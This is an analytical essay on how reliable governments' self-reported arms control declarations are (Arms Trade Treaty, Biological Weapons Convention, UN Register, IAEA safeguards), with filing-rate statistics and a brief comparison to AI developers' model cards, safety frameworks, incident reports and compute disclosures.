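# How reliable self-reported compliance disclosures are: the arms control record and what it predicts for AI developers

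## What a self-report is and how its reliability can be judged

A self-report is a statement a party makes about its own compliance. Many arms control agreements depend on such statements. Governments tell one another or an international body how many missiles they have deployed, which laboratories work on dangerous germs, or how many rifles they sold abroad last year, and the other parties use these reports to judge whether everyone is complying. A self-report that a treaty requires a state to make is called a declaration.

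Companies that develop artificial intelligence (AI) now write similar reports on what their models can do, what safeguards they promise, what has gone wrong and how much computing power they used. Some developers publish voluntarily, and some must report by law. Arms control has decades of experience with self-reports, compared with a few years for AI, so its record may offer hints about how far anyone can rely on what AI developers report.

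Audits, inspections and outside monitoring can cover the same subjects as a self-report, but the information comes from someone else. An auditor is a third party who examines an organisation's records and gives an opinion on them, and is often paid by that organisation. An inspector has the right under a treaty or law to enter a site and take measurements. Outside monitors need no permission and use satellite images, customs statistics, scientific papers and the news.

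The International Atomic Energy Agency (IAEA), which checks that states do not divert nuclear material to weapons, divides its information into three categories in its *Safeguards Glossary* (2022): what a state provides, what the agency learns from its own inspections and evaluations, and what it gets elsewhere, such as from open sources and third parties.

Verification means checking a self-report against evidence that the reporter does not control, and a good system can combine the two closely. For example, the operator of a nuclear fuel plant might enter each day's receipts and shipments into a secure electronic mailbox, and IAEA inspectors might then arrive at random and on short notice. The mailbox entry is still a self-report, but it is more reliable than an ordinary one because the operator must commit to a figure before knowing whether inspectors will check it.

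### Submission, completeness and accuracy

A system of self-reports is reliable to the extent that someone who had only the reports would form a true picture. For that, each party has to file its report (submission), the report has to contain everything it should (completeness), and what it contains has to be true (accuracy).

The second and third tests are standard in the field. *BWC Confidence‐Building Measures* (2024), a study of biological weapons reporting that draws on interviews with 53 experts, defines completeness and accuracy in much the same way. It also includes detail, meaning enough context to make sense of an entry. Detail can count as part of completeness, since a report with too little context to interpret is missing information it should contain. The IAEA likewise describes its work as assessing the "correctness and completeness" of what a state declares.

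A self-report can easily pass one test of reliability and fail another. South Africa filed its report on 2024 arms transfers on time, but Stohl and Bramlett (2025) note in *Ten Years of ATT Reporting* that it appears to have entered its imports in the export section of an old form and altered the category headings. A reader of the tables could therefore mistake weapons the country had bought for weapons it had sold. Nothing suggests an intention to deceive. A submission rate would count the report as a success even though it is apparently inaccurate.

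A self-report can be accurate but incomplete. A state might correctly list its maximum-containment laboratories for the other parties to the biological weapons treaty. But several of the experts in *BWC Confidence‐Building Measures* pointed out that much work on dangerous pathogens is done in laboratories with lower levels of containment, which the reports may not capture. The state could therefore satisfy the wording of its obligation and still leave out what a worried neighbour most wants to know. Whether the state or the form is to blame depends on what the report should contain.

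A report's reliability also depends on whether the reporter discloses what it left out. Poland noted in its 2024 arms trade report that the data exclude its donations to Ukraine, so readers know what is missing. The treaty allows states to withhold national security information.

A nil return is a report that there is nothing to declare. Madagascar, Monaco, Palau and Sierra Leone filed nil returns for both exports and imports of arms in 2024, and these may well be true. A nil return is much more informative than no report, which could mean that a country had no trade, lacked the staff to fill in the form or had something to hide. For that reason, a group of government experts reporting to the United Nations (2016) judged nil returns to be as important as returns that contain data.

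Nil returns, which declare that there is nothing to report, are hard to test. A sceptic can start by checking the sites on a list, but a ticked box offers no such starting point. If the box is wrong, the report is both incomplete and inaccurate. The risk grows when one nil return covers a long period, as with the "rolling" returns that the experts discussed, which remain valid for up to three years.

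The last case is a full and truthful report that only governments may read. China has only ever filed its arms trade reports in this restricted form. Even if those reports were perfect and passed all three tests, no journalist or researcher could confirm it. Public access is therefore better treated as a condition for judging reliability than as a part of it, since it determines who can apply the tests.

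### The arms control systems

The Biological Weapons Convention (BWC) has been in force since 1975 and bans the development, production and stockpiling of biological weapons. It has no verification system, so in 1986 the parties agreed to exchange annual reports, called confidence-building measures (CBMs), on laboratories, defence programmes, disease outbreaks and related matters. The treaty has 189 member states, and the reports are due by 15 April each year (BWC Implementation Support Unit, 2025).

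Parties still disagree about whether they are required or only invited to send these reports. The support unit, which has about four staff, counts the reports it receives but has neither the mandate nor the resources to analyse them. Guthrie (2025), in *Confidence-building and transparency at WG6*, notes broad agreement that the reports are not detailed enough to test compliance.

The Arms Trade Treaty (ATT), which the UN General Assembly adopted in 2013, regulates international trade in conventional weapons. *Status of Reporting* (Nijs, 2026) describes the two reports each party must submit. The initial report covers the laws and procedures that put the treaty into effect, and the annual report, due by 31 May, covers imports and exports. Parties may withhold commercially sensitive or national security information, and some let only other governments and the treaty's secretariat see their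 reports.

The UN Register of Conventional Arms is older, and no treaty requires governments to report to it. The General Assembly set it up in 1991 to make the arms trade more transparent, and UNODA, the UN's disarmament office, runs it. Governments are asked to report transfers of small arms and seven categories of major weapons. The UN General Assembly (2022) repeated the call for data by 31 May each year, including nil returns. The Acronym Institute identified the Register's main innovation as official data from governments, because private research institutes had previously supplied the figures.

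The Chemical Weapons Convention, in force since 1997, requires each party to declare any chemical weapons it holds and the plants that made them, and to report every year on civilian sites that handle certain chemicals. Unlike the biological weapons treaty, it has its own agency, the Organisation for the Prohibition of Chemical Weapons, whose inspectors visit declared sites.

Nuclear safeguards are the IAEA's system for accounting for nuclear material and checking states' reports. Under the Non-Proliferation Treaty, states without nuclear weapons submit an initial report on all their nuclear material and then report each change in the stock within 30 days of the end of the month in which it happened. Many have also accepted an additional protocol, which requires them to declare other activities, such as fuel-cycle research and equipment manufacture. Inspectors may examine the records, measure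 the material themselves and use seals and surveillance.

The United States and Russia exchanged data on their long-range nuclear forces under a series of treaties. The most recent, New START, entered into force in 2011 and capped each side at 1,550 deployed strategic warheads. It combined regular data exchanges with inspections that let each side confirm the other's declared forces, according to *After New START* (2026). Russia stopped sending data in 2023 and the United States followed (Federation of American Scientists, *The Aftermath*). New START, the last nuclear arms control agreement between the two countries, expired in February 2026 (Sasipornkarn, 2026, *Trump says new nuclear treaty needed to replace New START*). Talks on a replacement had not begun by late September (DeCamp, 2026, *Kremlin Says US-Russia Arms Control Talks Should Have Started ‘Yesterday’*).

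### The four AI disclosures

A model card is a document in which a developer describes a model's abilities, the tests it has run and the risks it has found. Long versions are called system cards. Developers usually publish these documents when they release the model. The developer chooses the tests, runs most of them and writes up the results, so it can leave out an unflattering test just as a state can leave a laboratory out of its declaration.

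A safety framework contains a developer's rules on which dangerous abilities trigger which safeguards. For instance, a company might commit to much tighter security once its tests show that a model could help a novice make a biological weapon. Because a framework is largely a set of promises, judging its accuracy means finding out whether the company does what it wrote. Arms control declarations rarely raise that problem, since most describe existing stocks and sites or past transfers.

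An incident report notifies an authority or the public that a model has caused, or nearly caused, serious harm. It is due only when such an event occurs. A developer that has filed none may have had no incidents, failed to notice one or withheld one, and outsiders cannot tell which unless the rules also require developers to report having had no incidents.

Compute reports give a model's training compute, the number of arithmetic operations used to train it. Several laws use this number as a threshold. Under the EU's AI Act, for example, a developer must notify the European Commission if a model's training compute exceeds 10^25 operations. This is the AI disclosure most like a count of warheads or kilograms of uranium, because in principle it has a right answer. The evidence for that answer is mostly in the records of the developer and of whoever supplied its chips.

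### Why unchecked systems look clean

The submission rate is easy to calculate from a list of the parties, a list of the filings and a cut-off date. The date needs a little care, because arms trade reports are due on 31 May but the secretariat in practice gives states until 7 June. Completeness and accuracy are much harder to measure, because someone has to know the truth from another source, and in many systems nobody has one.

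A system's known error rate can be badly misleading. It equals *e* × *d*, where *e* is the share of reports that are faulty and *d* is the chance that a check catches a fault. If a fifth of one system's reports are faulty and its checks catch half of those, its known error rate is 10 percent. If 40 percent of another system's reports are faulty and nobody checks them, its known error rate is zero, even though its reports are faulty twice as often.

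The same logic applies to a single declaration. Someone who thinks there is a 30 percent chance that it is faulty should lower that estimate to about 4 percent if a check that catches nine faults in ten finds nothing. Without a check, the estimate should stay at 30 percent, even after years without a scandal.

The arms control systems differ greatly in *d*. Every quarter the IAEA sends states a list of nuclear shipments and receipts that it has failed to match, so the system routinely reveals open discrepancies. The database of the UN Register also allows anyone to compare what an exporter reported with what the importer did. The BWC has no equivalent, since a laboratory has no trading partner whose report could be compared with its own, and no official body checks the reports for errors. Biological reports therefore probably have fewer known discrepancies than nuclear ones, but it would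 be a serious mistake to conclude from this that they are better.

Checks also differ in which faults they can catch. Measuring the uranium at a declared plant tests the declaration's accuracy, but it may reveal nothing about an undeclared plant. The IAEA uncovered Iraq's covert nuclear weapons programme in 1991. Four years later its Board reaffirmed that safeguards agreements should verify whether declarations are complete as well as correct, according to a timeline from the US Department of Energy (2021). Much of what outsiders know about the gaps in Syria's chemical weapons declaration comes from inspectors who could take samples and ask questions.

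Two reports can disagree without either being false. The Arms Trade Treaty lets states report either authorised or actual transfers, so an exporter may count a licence for rifles that the importer never received. Checkers also tend to look where they already have suspicions, so the faults they find are a poor sample of all faults and can make a closely watched state seem worse than an ignored one.

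For AI developers, *d* varies from one disclosure to the next. Once a model is publicly released, outsiders can rerun some of the tests in its model card and compare the results, although the developer may have tested a different version. They can estimate training compute only roughly. They may have no way to detect an incident inside a company unless an employee talks or the harm reaches someone outside.

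## How many states file their reports, and what changed the numbers

Six or seven in ten parties to the Arms Trade Treaty and to the Biological Weapons Convention now file their annual reports, and fewer than four in ten UN members report to the UN Register. Filing seems to be falling under the Arms Trade Treaty and rising under the Biological Weapons Convention. Parties filed 87 percent of the arms trade reports due for 2015, 69 percent for 2024 and 61 percent for 2025, although the treaty requires them. No more than half of the parties filed biological reports, which some regard as voluntary, until 2021, and about 62 percent filed in 2025.

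Most of the decline in arms trade reporting is an effect of how the rate works, and the rise in biological reporting seems to come largely from states that had never filed before. The two trends are therefore weak evidence that a legal duty does little good.

### The arms trade reports

Each annual report covers the previous calendar year, so reports for 2025 were due on 31 May 2026. Nijs, a policy officer at the treaty's secretariat, presented the figures below to the parties in August 2026. The "first rate" is the reporting rate the secretariat gave at the first yearly conference after the deadline, usually about three months later.

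| Year covered | Reports due | Filed by August 2026 | Rate in August 2026 | First rate | Share on time |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| 2015 | 61 | 53 | 87% | 72% | 49% |
| 2016 | 75 | 59 | 79% | 63% | 41% |
| 2017 | 89 | 67 | 75% | 54% | 42% |
| 2018 | 92 | 72 | 78% | 60% | 50% |
| 2019 | 97 | 75 | 77% | – | 38% |
| 2020 | 105 | 79 | 75% | 54% | 44% |
| 2021 | 110 | 80 | 73% | 57% | 44% |
| 2022 | 110 | 80 | 73% | 58% | 35% |
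| 2023 | 112 | 81 | 72% | 57% | 46% |
| 2024 | 113 | 78 | 69% | 64% | 44% |
| 2025 | 115 | 70 | 61% | 61% | 41% |

People usually quote the fourth column, but it makes recent years look worse than older ones because states file late, sometimes by many years, and every late report raises the rate for the year it covers. The rate for 2021 was 57 percent at the first conference after the deadline, 62 percent at a meeting in the next cycle, 72 percent in March 2026 and 73 percent in August. Between March and August 2026, the secretariat received 11 overdue reports covering eight years, all from the Bahamas, Samoa and Seychelles.

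It is fairer to compare the 2025 figure with the first rates for earlier years. On that basis, 61 percent is lower than the 64 percent for 2024 but higher than any other year since 2016. The drop from 2024 is only two reports, as 70 had arrived at that stage, compared with 72 a year earlier.

The 2025 rate will almost certainly rise. The rates for 2021, 2022 and 2023 have each risen about 15 percentage points since the secretariat first presented them. The 2024 rate started higher and has risen only 5 points in a year, perhaps because fewer states still had to file. A final rate of around 70 percent seems a reasonable guess for 2025.

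Growing membership also pulls the rate down. As more states joined, the number of reports due nearly doubled, from 61 for 2015 to 115 for 2025. The number filed also rose, from 53 for 2015 to 81 for 2023, but the rate fell by 15 points over that period. The ATT Working Group on Transparency and Reporting's *Chair's Report to CSP12* (2026) gives a filing rate for 2024, as of March 2026, of 83 percent among the 61 states that had owed a report for 2015, compared with 68 percent overall.

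The overall filing rate is a weighted average, *r* = *w* × *r*(old) + (1 − *w*) × *r*(new), where *w* is the share of reports due from the original 61 states, *r*(old) is the filing rate among those states, and *r*(new) is the rate among states that joined later. For 2024, *w* was 61/113, or 0.54. With *r* at 0.68 and *r*(old) at 0.83, *r*(new) is about 0.50, so about half of the states that joined later filed for 2024.

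If the original group had kept filing at 87 percent and the newer members had filed at 50 percent, the overall rate would have been about 70 percent. New members therefore account for roughly 17 points of the 19-point drop from 87 to 68 percent. The remaining two points may not reflect slippage either, because states had ten years to send in their 2015 reports and only ten months to send in those for 2024.

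It is less clear why newer members file less. The secretariat points out that many of them have no established national system for controlling arms transfers, and a government that does not license or record its imports would struggle to report them. Another possible explanation is that the states that joined the treaty first cared most about it. The figures fit either explanation, and both are probably partly true.

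States also tend to be consistent in whether they file. In March 2026, 63 percent of parties had submitted every report they owed, five points below the share that had filed for 2024. Roughly nine in ten of the states that filed for 2024 therefore had a complete record, counting late reports. A missing report usually comes from a state that misses many.

The share of reports that arrive on time has stayed between 35 and 50 percent since the system began, with no obvious trend. That is fairly low, given that the deadline falls on the same day every year.

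### The biological reports

The BWC and Arms Trade Treaty figures are easy to misread side by side because they assign reports to years differently. The BWC total for 2024 counts reports that arrived in 2024 and describe activities in 2023. The Arms Trade Treaty rate for 2024 counts reports on transfers made in 2024, which were due in mid-2025.

No more than half of the treaty's parties filed a report in any year until 2021, according to *BWC Confidence‐Building Measures*. CBW Events, the analyst Richard Guthrie's reporting service on the treaty's meetings, describes a small peak in 2016, when a review conference drew attention to the subject, then a dip in 2017 and growth since. Parties filed 106 reports in 2023 and 113 in 2024. CBW Events reported that the 2025 total had reached 117 by 9 December, the sixth annual record in a row. That is 62 percent of the 189 parties.

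No comparable total for 2026 has appeared yet. CBW Events' *The Ninth Session of the BWC Working Group* (2026), which covers the August talks, does not include one. The parties next meet on 14–16 December 2026, and such meetings normally consider the support unit's annual report.

The number of states that met the 15 April deadline rose from 39 in 2020 to 67 in 2025. That is still only about 35 percent of parties, so most parties file late or not at all. The best source for these figures is a briefing that Daniel Feakes, chief of the support unit, gave to the parties in August 2025, recorded in an automatic transcript, the United Nations' *The Sixth Session of the Working Group* (2025).

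The date of a count also matters. In 2025 the total was 67 in mid-April, 102 in mid-August, 108 on 12 September and 117 in early December. Anyone who took the April figure as final would have concluded that only a third of parties report.

The timing of reports also makes recent growth look faster than it was. Feakes said in August 2025 that the unit had received 14 more reports than at the same point in 2024, and he expected a new record. By early December the 2025 total was a record, but only four reports above the full 2024 total. Most of the August gain seems to have come from states filing earlier in the year, and only a little from more states filing.

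About 72 of the 189 parties were missing from the 2025 total. Of these, 35 had never submitted a report by August 2025, and the other 37 or so had filed at least once but had lapsed or filed irregularly. Another 63 parties had filed in each of the previous six years.

### The UN Register

In the early 2000s, more than 100 governments reported to the UN Register in a typical year. Recent participation is much lower, with 65 reports for 2021, 79 for 2022, 72 for 2023, 76 for 2024 and 72 for 2025. Each total is the sum of two numbers from Nijs, which appear to be the reports in the Register's database and further reports on the UN disarmament office's website. The 2025 total is about 37 percent of the UN's 193 members, but it dates from August 2026 and may still rise.

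New members cannot explain the decline in Register reports as they explain the arms trade one. The UN has gained only a handful of members since 2000, so governments that used to report must have stopped. The Register is the clearest case of this among the three series.

### What the filers cover

A submission rate counts every party equally, so Samoa's report raises the Arms Trade Treaty's rate as much as France's does. The rate leaves out states that have not joined the treaty.

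That omission is large. *Status of Participation* (Solmirano, 2026) found that 33 of the 50 biggest arms exporters of 2021–2025 were parties to the Arms Trade Treaty, 11 had signed without joining and 5 had done neither. The parties account for somewhat under half of world arms exports, and the signatories for a similar share. The signatories include the United States, by far the largest exporter, which has said it does not intend to join. Russia has not signed.

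The states that actually file account for at most the same share of exports as all the parties together. Even if every party reported every transfer on time, export reports would still be missing for more than half of the world's arms trade. Some of that trade would appear in parties' import reports, because many of them buy from the United States. Some filed reports are open only to other governments, so the public sees even less.

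The BWC has a milder version of the same problem. Nearly every state belongs to it, and 117 filed reports in 2025, almost as many states as the Arms Trade Treaty has members. But according to the BWC Implementation Support Unit, Israel has neither signed nor joined, and Egypt and Syria have signed but not ratified. Statistics on missing reports leave out these three states, although their neighbours might well want to know more about them than about most of the parties that failed to file.

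### Legal duty

Some explanations for these numbers have much better evidence than others. Nobody has run an experiment in which some states got a portal or a training course and others did not. The best available evidence is whether filing changed after a measure was introduced. Some explanations rest only on the opinions of officials who prepare or collect the reports.

Legal duty belongs mostly in the second group. Neither the Arms Trade Treaty nor the BWC has changed the status of its reports, so participation can't be compared before and after such a change. *BWC Confidence‐Building Measures* says the dispute over whether biological reports are obligatory "likely contributes" to low participation, which is a plausible judgement rather than a measured effect. In August 2025, according to CBW Events, several delegations supported making the reports mandatory to end the dispute.

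Comparing systems gives some support to the idea that a duty to report raises filing rates. The Register covers similar weapons to the Arms Trade Treaty and has the same deadline, but it is voluntary. It gets reports from 37 percent of the states asked, while the treaty gets them from 61 to 69 percent of the states obliged to report. The comparison is weak, though, because states that chose to join an arms trade treaty are presumably keener on transparency than UN members in general. The BWC also weakens the case, since its filing rate is now about the same as the treaty's rate for 2025, with no agreed duty to file.

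The duty to file cannot explain the growth in biological reports since 2017, because that duty did not change. Review conferences were calling on parties to file long before the numbers rose.

Domestic legal duties may matter more than international ones. Feakes listed as a main obstacle that many officials who prepare biological reports have no legal authority to demand information from other ministries. An international obligation might do little in such a country, because the official cannot make the health or defence ministry provide the information. The support unit drew this observation from its contacts with states, and nobody has tested it against the filing record.

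### Forms, portals and partial reports

Both treaties have tried electronic filing, and neither case suggests that it raises submission rates much. States filed 13 reports for 2018 through the Arms Trade Treaty's online tool, or 18 percent of the total. Its use has since declined, to 6 reports for 2025, or about 8 percent. Most states fill in the treaty's standard template as a document and send it in.

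The secretariat asked parties why, and 20 replied. According to the ATT Working Group on Transparency and Reporting, they mostly blamed a lack of awareness or training and said they preferred a Word or PDF file that they could edit offline, which makes sense if several ministries have to fill in parts of the same form. At least half said they would be more likely to use the tool if it carried over entries from the previous year's report and had clearer error checks, and nearly all wanted the templates in Excel. These stated preferences, from fewer than a fifth of the parties, may explain why the tool failed, but they are not evidence that a better one would bring in reports from states that now send nothing.

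The BWC's portal has done better, though it has not obviously changed the number of reports filed. The support unit opened a first version in 2018 and released a rebuilt one in March 2024. Of the 102 reports that had arrived by mid-August 2025, 30 came through the portal and most of the rest came by email. The number of reports had already reached a new high in each of the four years before the rebuild. It then rose by seven in 2024 and by at least four in 2025, so there is no visible jump. The portal may have helped states to file sooner or to find one another's reports, but the growth would probably have happened anyway. Some delegations have warned against making a portal the only way to file, because that could shut out states that cannot use it.

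Easier forms cannot explain the rise either. Feakes told the parties that the biological forms have had no major revision since 1991 and only minor changes in 2011, so the whole recent rise took place with the same forms. According to CBW Events, the forms have stayed largely the same because parties worry that simpler ones would carry less useful information and more demanding ones would bring in fewer reports.

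Japan has promoted a way around this, in which a state first files only the forms for which it already has the information and adds the others in later years. Delegations broadly supported this "step-by-step" approach in 2025, as long as it remained a transition to full reports. It could well have increased the numbers, since a partial report presumably counts toward the total just as a full one does. But no one has published how many states have used it or how many went on to file in full, so the case for it rests on opinion. A drawback is that it raises the submission rate with reports that are incomplete by design.

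### Help with a first report

The best-supported explanation for the rise in biological reporting is that many states filed for the first time. The number of parties that had never filed a report fell from 62 in 2020 to 35 in August 2025. One state filed its first report in 2020, and nine did in the first seven and a half months of 2025.

The number of reports rose by at least 23, from no more than 94 in 2020 (half the number of parties) to 117 in 2025. Over almost the same period, at least 27 states filed for the first time. If most of them kept filing, they explain most or all of the increase.

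It is harder to tell whether they did so because of outside help. The support unit has run 55 training events since 2022, with 1,888 participants from 145 parties. It focuses on states that have never filed or file irregularly, and also offers a guide in six languages, an online course and feedback on drafts. Feakes thinks the first report is the hardest, and that states that complete it tend to keep filing.

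Training probably explains some of the rise since 2022, but its share is unknown. The run of record years began in 2020, before the training events did. The unit trains states that ask for it, so the participants may be the ones that had already decided to start reporting. And because 145 of the 189 parties have taken part, only 44 are left as a comparison group.

In the Middle East, most states that start filing reports keep doing so. Of the region's 19 parties, 17 have filed at least once since 1987, and 13 have filed in at least three of the past five years. Comoros, the region's newest party, held a workshop in July 2025 that covered how to prepare a report. It had not filed by mid-September, but it is too soon to call that a failure.

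Officials' accounts of why states need help are consistent with this. At a workshop in late 2024, the support unit polled about 60 national officials who handle biological reports. Almost half said they needed guidance or significant assistance to prepare one, and 42 percent had been doing the job for only one or two years. A third spent more than two weeks on the report. Bhutan's delegation argued in 2025 that the main obstacle is a lack of resources rather than political will, and other delegations echoed it. A government with weak motivation would have good reason to say the same, so these statements deserve some skepticism.

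States also get help with arms trade reporting, but the results are less visible. The EU pays for training materials, better templates and tailored support for states that request it. The Stockholm International Peace Research Institute (SIPRI) used money from the treaty's trust fund to help Cameroon write a manual on how its ministries should compile the report. The Central African Republic and Togo submitted their first annual reports in 2026, according to Control Arms' *Transparency and Reporting* (2026). Yet about half of the newer members still do not file, and the average first rate has risen only modestly, from 54 percent for 2020 to 61 percent for 2025. When the chair of the working group asked parties in March 2026 for new initiatives to promote reporting, nobody proposed any.

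### One report for two systems

States can also permit the arms trade secretariat to forward their annual report to the UN as their entry in the Register. The share of reports with this permission has grown steadily, from 31 of 80 (39 percent) for 2021 to 41 of 70 (59 percent) for 2025.

If Nijs's tallies for the Register include the forwarded reports, as seems likely, those reports made up more than half of its entries for 2025. Without them, the totals are 34 for 2021 and 31 for 2025, with a high of 44 for 2022. Reusing reports this way may therefore be keeping the Register from shrinking further, though some of the 41 states would surely have filed separately if they had to. Reuse is the only measure in this group with both a yearly record of its use and an outcome to compare it with.

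Reusing an existing report takes a state almost no effort, yet 29 of the 70 states that filed for 2025 had not given permission. Some of them probably report to the Register on their own, and others may not want their data in a public database. Reuse also doesn't help states that have no arms trade report to forward.

### Fatigue and readers

People who work on these treaties often blame reporting fatigue, the idea that officials tire of filling in forms for different bodies. The figures support this for the Register, where a stable group of countries became less likely to report over two decades. They do not support it for the arms trade reports. The original parties have been filing longest, so fatigue should affect them most, but 83 percent of them had reported for 2024 within ten months of the deadline. The states that file least joined recently. In the biological system, too, 63 parties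 have filed six years running while the total kept growing.

Reporting fatigue could still be a problem for some governments with small staffs, but it would be hard to distinguish from a lack of capacity because either would lead to a missing report.

Another suggestion is that states would take more trouble over their reports if somebody read them. At the same 2024 workshop, 29 percent of the officials said they never looked at other states' biological reports, 30 percent hardly ever did, and only 7 percent did so regularly. Most of those who answered therefore spend days or weeks writing a type of report that they rarely or never read. CBW Events suggests that uncertainty about what the reports achieve may discourage filing. Of those polled, 77 percent saw value in discussing the reports collectively.

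However, there is little sign that having readers does much to make states file, though it may well affect how carefully they fill in the forms. The number of states filing biological reports has repeatedly reached new highs, even though very few people read the reports. Arms trade reports have had a dedicated outside audience for years in the ATT Monitor, a Control Arms project that analyses each year's reports and publishes profiles of the countries that report publicly, but their number has not grown faster.

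## What filed reports leave out or get wrong by mistake

Outsiders can learn fairly little from many of the reports that governments file. When Control Arms analysed the arms trade reports for 2024, 68 percent of parties had filed one, but only 23 percent had filed one that it considered detailed enough to be meaningfully transparent. About a third of the filed reports met that standard, which is the campaign group's own, and more would meet a looser one. Nobody seems to have made a similar count for biological reports.

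A government can file a poor report without meaning to deceive anyone. The form may not cover the activity that matters, officials may read a term differently from their counterparts abroad, or the treaty may let them leave a figure out. Deliberate concealment also leaves gaps, and a reader often can't tell those gaps from innocent ones.

### What the biological forms miss

A biological report has a cover page and six forms, one of them in two parts. The table draws on the list of forms in *BWC Confidence‐Building Measures* and on what the experts interviewed for that study thought was missing.

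| Form | What a state reports | What the form can miss |
|---|---|---|
| A, part 1 | Research centres and laboratories | Dangerous work in laboratories below the highest containment level |
| A, part 2 | Biodefence programmes | Work that the state does not class as biodefence |
| B | Unusual disease outbreaks | Little, though public services carry the same news sooner |
| C | Scientific publications | Research programmes that have not led to a paper |
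| E | Laws and regulations | How the state applies them |
| F | Past offensive programmes | Programmes that the state does not acknowledge |
| G | Vaccine plants | Plants that make animal vaccines |

The gap in the first row is probably the most serious. Laboratories fall into four biosafety levels, with level 4 for the most dangerous germs, and the forms may miss high-risk work at levels 2 and 3. Leaving those laboratories out is partly sensible, because adding them would be very hard for a country with a large research sector.

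Private research is missing for a different reason. The forms date from the end of the Cold War, when governments worried about large, secret state programmes making battlefield weapons. Biotechnology has since spread to universities and companies, and many of their facilities don't appear in the reports, so an official could complete the forms correctly and still leave out much of the country's relevant capacity. Staff numbers and laboratory space have also become less informative, because researchers can now do on a small scale some work that once required large-scale production.

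On the cover page, a state can tick "nothing new to declare" for any form, which refers readers back to an earlier report. Several delegations also start each year from the previous year's submission, which saves a lot of work but presumably carries old mistakes forward.

Arms trade reports can go out of date in a similar way. Parties are supposed to update their initial reports when their export and import controls change. Nijs counted 94 initial reports and only eight updates by August 2026, more than ten years after the treaty entered into force. Some of the initial reports were probably accurate when filed but are wrong now.

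### Why officials leave things out

The fullest account of why biological reports are incomplete comes from the same interview study, by Matthew Shearer and colleagues at Johns Hopkins University. Between May 2023 and January 2024 they held 37 interviews with 53 people from 24 countries, of whom 38 worked on or with national delegations and 15 were independent experts. They promised not to attribute remarks to individuals. They tagged passages in the transcripts with 73 labels for topics and opinions, then chose which themes to analyse based on how often the labels appeared.

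Many interviewees worried that reports leave out information or get it wrong, deliberately or not. Some of the causes they gave were innocent. Countries differ on what counts as biodefence, and key terms change meaning in translation. Officials make mistakes when collecting data, and a government with few staff may not know about every relevant programme or have time to check the report before sending it.

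Some gaps may be deliberate. Several interviewees argued that, without a legal duty, states share only what they want to. Some thought that states rarely report anything incriminating or not already available elsewhere. If that is right, the reports add little to what a diligent reader could find without them, and are least informative about what would most concern a neighbouring state. But these are suspicions about other governments' motives, and should carry less weight than a delegation's account of its own difficulties.

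Mistakes also survive because no official body reviews the contents of the reports. No one is responsible for comparing a laboratory list with published research, or for asking a government why it no longer lists a site it listed the year before. States can raise questions with one another, but only a few delegations described doing so. Reviewing the reports is harder because states may file in any of the UN's six official languages and the support unit does not translate them. One interviewee recalled an estimate of about $1 million a year for manual translation, nearly half of the treaty's annual budget. The rebuilt portal offers automatic translation, but only for public reports.

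The study is good evidence of the kinds of fault that occur but weak evidence of how common they are. The researchers recorded opinions without judging whether they were correct, and they did not check any reports against other evidence. *BWC Confidence‐Building Measures* reports that about half the invitations to delegations went unanswered and that most participating states had long histories of filing. Those states know the forms well, but the worst reports may come from states that did not take part.

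### Secret American research

Disputes over scope are hardest when the work is secret. In September 2001 *The New York Times* revealed three American projects. The Central Intelligence Agency (CIA) had built and tested a model of a Soviet germ bomb, without a fuse. Pentagon experts had assembled a small germ factory in Nevada from commercially available equipment. The Pentagon also planned to recreate a potentially more dangerous strain of anthrax, first made by Russian scientists, to test whether the American vaccine worked against it. The tests of the bomb and the factory used harmless substitutes for real germs.

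Officials said all three projects were defensive because they were aimed at understanding what an enemy might do. The treaty permits defensive research. But critics said the United States had not mentioned the projects in its annual biological reports, which the public could not read at the time.

If the projects were legal because they were biodefence, as officials argued, they seem to belong on the form for biodefence programmes. A government could reply that the form requires only a summary of a programme's principal activities, which can omit a single classified project. It could also treat the CIA's work as intelligence analysis and leave it out. Neither reply is absurd, and no official body had the authority to decide whether either was right.

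Poor coordination may also have contributed. Former officials told the newspaper that even the White House had not known the full extent of the work, and whoever compiled the annual report may not have known about it either. The secrecy was certainly deliberate, but that doesn't show that anyone meant to file a false report.

### Withheld figures and bare totals

Gaps in arms trade reports are more visible because governments often mark them. The standard template has a box to tick if a party has withheld commercially sensitive or national security information. Stohl and Bramlett found that 15 of the 50 states with public reports for 2024 had withheld something.

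The quality of the explanations varied. Belgium wrote that it had withheld, for security reasons, the number of Sidewinder missiles it sent to Ukraine, and the Netherlands did much the same for its F-16 aircraft. Australia and Denmark ticked the box but left the quantity blank for some exports to Ukraine. A reader can tell what is missing from Belgium's entry, but has to guess whether a blank was left on purpose or by mistake.

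The template also lets a state report the financial value of a transfer instead of the number of weapons. Australia used this option for armed drones it sent to Ukraine. The value is less useful than a count but better than a blank entry.

Some states report totals without naming the other country involved. Iceland reported only how many weapons it exported and imported. Norway recorded some exports as going to "multiple states", and Botswana said its imports came from "various" ones. Of the 46 states that reported imports, five did not name the exporting country for any import. Such totals may be accurate, but nobody can use them to trace a particular shipment.

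The United Kingdom has submitted every report it owed, but it listed no imports for 2015 to 2021, even though it was one of the world's ten largest importers of small arms in the late 2010s. It began to report imports of major weapons for 2022 and of small arms for 2024. The Czech Republic leaves out imports from other EU countries, on the grounds that those countries report them as exports. This avoids duplication, but it also prevents readers from checking the exporters' figures against the importer's.

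### Comparing exporters with importers

Every arms transfer has a seller and a buyer, so if both report it, the entries should match. In the first year of the UN Register, they often did not. SIPRI's *Arms Watch* identified 192 transfers in the reports for 1992. In 51 of them, one of the two governments had sent no report to the Register, so the entries could not be compared. SIPRI (2015) made the same comparison using early reports for 2014. The table covers transfers for which both governments had sent reports.

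| Year of transfers | Transfers compared | Both listed it, figures agree | Both listed it, figures differ | Only one listed it |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 1992 | 141 | 51 (36%) | 17 (12%) | 73 (52%) |
| 2014 | 50 | 5 (10%) | 6 (12%) | 39 (78%) |

The two rows are not fully comparable. For 1992, SIPRI counted figures as agreeing if they were within 15 percent, while for 2014 it required an exact match. The 2014 sample is also small, because few governments had reported by then. In both years, though, more than four-fifths of the mismatches were transfers that one side had not listed, so omissions were much more common than wrong numbers.

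Arms trade reports have the same problem. Control Arms' *CSP2018 WGTR Intervention* (2018) noted a number of mismatches in 2016 between states' reported imports and the corresponding exports. It also said that some states gave less information in their arms trade reports than in their reports to the UN Register.

For 1992, the United States reported sending Greece 492 tanks, but Greece reported receiving 347, nearly 30 percent fewer. The two allies had little reason to mislead the world about a transfer that both had made public.

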